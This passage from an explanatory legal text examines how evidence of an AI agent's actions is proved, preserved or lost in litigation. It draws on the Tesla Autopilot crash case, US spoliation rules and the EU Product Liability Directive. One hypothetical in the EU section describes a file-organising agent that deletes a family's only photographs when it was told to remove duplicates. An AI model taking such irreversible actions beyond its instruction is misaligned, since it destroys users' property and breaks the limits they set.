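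| Is it hearsay? | It depends on the entry | Probably not, if software issued it automatically |
| Is it reliable? | The operator could have altered entries before signing | The operator cannot alter it, but the shop wants the sale to stand |
| What does it prove? | What the operator recorded about the message and the order | The shop's system recorded a $140 order at 9:47 p.m. |

The shopper can authenticate the receipt without the operator's help. Under Rule 901(b)(9), her expert can explain how the signature works and use a public registry to show that the key belongs to the shop. If the judge treats the receipt as the shop's own statement, the shopper would need the business-records exception and a certificate from someone at the shop.

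The case depends on the 9:42 p.m. message, which only the log contains. The receipt is better evidence of the purchase, but nobody disputes the purchase. The operator's signature adds little if the operator signed the log after the customer complained. If it signed the log that night and sent a checkpoint to an outsider, she cannot plausibly claim that an employee invented the message to defeat her lawsuit. Even then, the harness might have attached another customer's message to her account, or someone else might have been using her phone.

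In a civil case, the jury decides what is more likely than not, so it can reach a verdict without ruling out every such possibility, even on records that are undecidable under Zhao's method. The jury can also weigh testimony from the shopper, who can be cross-examined, while the model cannot.

The receipt could still help her if it conflicts with the log. Suppose the operator's log lists the toaster at $90. The receipt and her card statement would prove that the log was wrong about an order placed five minutes after the disputed message. The operator would then have to explain why the jury should trust the log's earlier entry about the message.

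## When records are withheld, deleted or lost

The shopper who sued over the $140 toaster could read the operator's log, but the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal car crash, needed data that the manufacturer said it did not have. Although the dispute was about whether a driver-assistance system was defective, not whether an agent had permission to act, the problem of proof was much the same.

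### The crash and the missing snapshot

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

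After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs its recent data into a file called a *snapshot* and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car detected and how it planned to move. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, all automatically.

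About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

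Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's account of its search. Tesla said it found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs. It said it then looked for the snapshot under the Autopilot computer's identification number and the trip's number, found it under neither, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no more log data to produce.

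### The recovery

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two control units from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They also hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected strongly, because starting the unit can trigger software updates that put old data at risk.

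After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on terms for accessing the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the hacker opened a forensic copy of the unit's contents that October and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

In the video he made from the data, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, these detections would have come roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

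### What the judge found

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. A manager on the Autopilot team had testified that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden data that helped its case.

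The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or to treat the Autopilot defect as proven. Such a severe penalty normally requires a deliberate or bad-faith violation, harm to the other side's case, and proof that a milder penalty would not be enough. Bloom refused in April 2025. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, and she called its failure negligent. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot, including their lawyers' and experts' fees.

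She reasoned in part that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, three months before trial. Recovering the data therefore weakened their case for a severe penalty. But if they had failed to recover it, they would probably have had no case for any penalty, because nobody outside Tesla could have shown that the snapshot existed.

A Florida judge, Michael Robinson, made the later finding of "willful" misconduct in a different wrongful-death suit against Tesla, as one Electrek report shows. A subsequent Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, wrongly attributes the finding to the judge in this case.

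### The verdict and the appeal

According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33% in August 2025. It awarded $59 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's 33% share of this compensation is about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

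It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses to testify solely about the data. According to the motion, Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. The plaintiffs' main expert told the press she thought the jury had punished a cover-up. Two outside specialists quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead pointed to Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its decision to let Autopilot run on unsuitable roads.

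In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

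### Why a cloud agent leaves no such device

The plaintiffs recovered the snapshot because a second copy existed on hardware that Tesla did not control. Tesla's software had written that copy, so it was not independent evidence, but Tesla could not quietly change it once the police had the unit. Recovery was also possible because the car had only marked the data for deletion, which leaves it readable until something overwrites it.

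The plaintiffs were also lucky. Insurers often sell wrecked cars for parts, and Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, has had cases where the parts ended up all over North America. The plaintiffs found someone who could decode Tesla's unpublished data format, which would have been unnecessary under a rule like the one on crash recorders. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the data from a crash today.

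An agent in a company's cloud usually runs in a temporary environment that the company deletes when the task ends. The data sits on drives that many customers share. If it is encrypted, as it often is, it becomes unreadable once the host discards the key. Police cannot seize the agent's computer and keep it as evidence.

An agent that runs on the user's own machine is closer to the Tesla, because it may leave records there. A browser assistant such as Comet may leave a browsing history and saved pages, and some coding agents keep full transcripts on the user's disk. Once a dispute begins, the user should stop using the agent and have someone copy the disk before updating or reinstalling anything.

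### Evidence from banks, shops and mail providers

If the platform has nothing or will not share it, the next step is to ask everyone else the agent dealt with. For the toaster, they might hold the following:

| Record holder | What it can usually show | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | The shop, the amount and the date | The item and the shopper's limit |
| Shop | The item, the account, the delivery address and the internet address of the order | Who or what was using the account |
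| Mail provider | Who wrote to whom and when | Whether an agent or a person wrote the message |
| Login provider | When someone signed in, and from which device | What that person then approved |

In an American lawsuit, a party can send a *subpoena*, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, to people and companies outside the case. The recipient can object that the request is too broad or costly, and a judge then decides. English courts can also order outsiders to disclose documents that are likely to support one side's case or damage the other's and are necessary for a fair result. A European suing at home can ask a US federal court to order an American company to produce evidence for that case, though the judge may refuse.

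In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally prevents email providers from disclosing the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena. They may disclose other records, such as the time of a message and the addresses involved. To get the text, a litigant usually has to ask the sender or the recipient, and a court can order a party to produce messages from her own account.

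These records probably don't include the shopper's private instruction to her assistant, but they can still provide indirect evidence of what she authorized. For example, if the card issuer's records show that she disputed the charge within an hour, she is less likely to have approved it.

Subpoenas also cost too much for many disputes, since a lawyer would charge more than $140 to draft the first one. For small purchases, disputing the charge with the card issuer is more practical, because the shop then has to answer with its own evidence or risk losing the money.

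### Preservation orders and neutral experts

A letter demanding that the platform keep its records costs almost nothing. In American law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and the letter makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected one. The letter should name the agent, the account and the hours in question, and ask the company to switch off automatic deletion. A bank or shop that is not a party to the dispute generally has no such duty merely because someone wrote to it, so the claimant should subpoena it early or ask a judge to order it to keep its records.

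Courts can order companies to preserve records on a very large scale. In May 2025, during a copyright suit by the New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order protected the plaintiffs' evidence but reduced the privacy of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. A dispute over what one agent did needs a far narrower preservation order.

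If there is a serious risk that a company will destroy evidence, an English court can issue a search order without warning the company first. The claimant's representatives can then enter its premises and copy files while an independent lawyer supervises. French courts can order an expert to secure evidence before any lawsuit begins, if the applicant has a legitimate reason.

American federal judges can appoint neutral experts too. An expert looking for an agent's log could work on the platform's own systems, search the backups, and report only the entries on the disputed order, which would protect other customers' messages and the company's code. This would also have suited the Tesla dispute, in which the company searched for its own data and the plaintiffs had to rely on its account of the result. A neutral expert might have asked in 2023 whether the car had recorded a successful upload.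 But the parties usually have to pay the expert, and an expert cannot find logs that no longer exist.

### The user's own copies

The user can collect some evidence without going to court. Under the GDPR, she can ask the operator for a copy of her personal data, which should include her messages to the agent. The operator normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. In the UK, it is a crime to delete data to avoid answering such a request. Some services have an export button that produces a copy of the conversation in minutes, and she should use it before she complains.

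The operator can object that the user edited her copy. A screenshot is especially easy to fake. An emailed order confirmation is better evidence, because many companies' mail servers add a DKIM signature that covers the text and the main headers. If she saves the original message file and the sender's public key that day, an expert can later check that nobody changed the text. A forwarded or printed copy does not keep the signature.

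### Lost evidence in US federal courts

If no copy of the evidence survives, the court has to decide how to treat its absence. An English court set out one approach in 1722, in *Armory v. Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The court told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. This is an *adverse inference*, a presumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence.

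For electronic records, US federal courts follow Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since 2015. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one.
- The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Nobody can restore it or replace it from another source.

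If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting the shopper tell the jury that the operator lost the conversation. The court must find that the operator intended to deprive her of the evidence before it can instruct the jury to presume that the conversation was unfavourable to the operator, or enter judgment against the operator.

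Suppose the operator deletes conversations after 30 days. If the shopper first complains on day 40, the operator probably broke no duty, because it had no reason to expect a lawsuit when it deleted her conversation. If she threatens to sue on day 10 and an employee forgets to stop the deletion, the court can repair the harm but cannot presume what the conversation said. If the model's provider still has a copy, Rule 37(e) does not apply, because the copy replaces what the operator lost. Bloom decided the Tesla dispute under a different part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying orders to produce evidence.

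The penalty for losing evidence depends heavily on intent. In a suit against the retailer AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff, but it could impose only the milder measures because it did not find intent. In *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the defendants lost the case over destroyed evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) reports that one of them, the self-driving start-up AllRide, had left on an automatic deletion setting that erased emails across the company. AllRide had also moved to disappearing messages after the court ordered it to preserve evidence, which made carelessness a much less convincing explanation.

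Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference even when a party had been merely negligent. The court in *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC* explains that the committee that amended the rule wanted to end this practice because inconsistent standards were making companies spend "excessive effort and money" on keeping records. The change also makes sense because an accidental loss is weak evidence of what a log contained, while a company that destroys a log on purpose probably knows that the log would hurt its case.

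But intent is hard for an outsider to prove, because the operator usually also has the messages that would show why the log disappeared. The rule also gives operators little reason to keep logs before anyone complains. An operator that routinely deletes everything after a week faces less risk under the rule than one that keeps records for years and then mishandles them.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

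The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product, including software used through the cloud. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two articles make this easier.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This would have helped the Tesla plaintiffs, who complained that the data they received was in an unusable format. The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence on similar terms.

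Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In technically complex cases, Article 10 also lets a claimant show only that the defect or causal link is likely, if proving it remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

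Suppose an agent for organising home computers deletes a family's only copy of ten years of photographs. The family has the empty folder and an instruction that told the agent only to remove duplicates. The court orders the agent's maker to disclose the session log, and the maker refuses. The court then presumes that the agent was defective. It probably also presumes that the defect caused the loss, since lost files are typical of a faulty file organiser. The maker could still try to prove that a family member deleted the photographs.

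The outcome is less certain if the maker deleted the log before the family complained. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the presumption may not apply if the maker truthfully replies that the log no longer exists. The family could still rely on the rule for complex cases, or argue that deleting photographs that were not duplicates was an obvious malfunction. According to the preamble, a product can also break mandatory safety requirements if it lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. The AI Act's logging duty could eventually make this apply to high-risk AI systems, but the duty does not cover a home file organiser.

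### What the directive does not cover

The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. An agent released earlier generally stays under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure. An update can bring it under the new rules if the update substantially modifies the agent, though it may be hard to tell which updates do. The new rules also exclude free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

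December 9 is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Progress varies by country, and the German cabinet approved a draft law only in December 2025. If a country is late, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for professional purposes. The family can therefore claim for its photographs, but a shop whose agent wiped its customer database cannot. Overspending by $40 on a toaster is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover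 on its own. It does not cover discrimination either, so it would not help the job applicant whom the hiring agent rejected.

A defect is also different from exceeding authority, so a court that presumes a defect has not decided what the user permitted. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that buys the wrong shirt because the user's words were ambiguous may be safe, while one with full permission to control a home's heating may be dangerously defective even when it does exactly what its owner allowed.

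The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, would have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to preserve and disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. It also covered harm other than injury and damage to property or data, so it could have helped the rejected applicant. But it would not have helped the shopper get disclosure, because her assistant is not high-risk. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

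### Better records or shifted burdens

Lawmakers can respond to missing evidence by requiring better records or by changing who loses when there are none. These choices protect different people:

| Response | Whom it protects | Whom it can wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring better records | Whichever side is telling the truth | People whose private messages the company stores, and anyone whom a false entry contradicts |
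| Penalising only deliberate destruction | Companies that lose records by accident | Users whose evidence a careless company lost |
| Making the company prove its case whenever its records are missing | Users who cannot see inside the system | Companies that acted properly but lost the proof |

Suppose an operator has lost its records of 100 disputed orders, each for $140, and 60 of the customers are right that they never gave permission. If the customers have to prove this and cannot, those 60 lose $8,400. Requiring the operator to prove permission does less harm in this case, since it would wrongly refund only the other 40, at a cost of $5,600. But if news of the lost records attracts another 100 false claims of the same size, the wrongful refunds rise to $19,600. Good records would have prevented most errors of both kinds.

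Shifting the burden of proof gains the shopper little if the losing company cannot pay, as when the start-up behind the assistant is bankrupt. A mandate saved by the shop is still useful in that case. But better records help only if someone created them before the dispute, and shifting the burden gives a company a reason to pay for them. It has little reason to do so if it wins whenever they are missing.

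Payment law has combined the two for years in disputes over whether a customer authorised a payment, a question very close to whether an agent had authority. When a US credit card issuer sues a customer over a charge, federal law requires the issuer to prove that the use was authorised. Under the EU's 2015 directive on payment services, if a customer denies authorising a payment, her provider must prove that it was authenticated and accurately recorded. The provider's record that someone used her card or app is "not necessarily" enough to prove that she authorised it. These rules have given banks good reason to invest in stronger checks and better logs.

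These rules do not settle what happens when a customer has given an agent her card. In the US, authorised use includes use by someone with apparent authority, so an issuer might argue that she authorised the $140 purchase by connecting the card to her assistant. Lawmakers could extend these rules to agents by requiring the operator to prove what limits its customer set, and by accepting as proof a mandate that she signed and the shop kept. An honest operator could then protect itself without the expense of storing every conversation. A shop that checked a valid mandate should not bear the loss, because it could not have known what the operator failed to keep.
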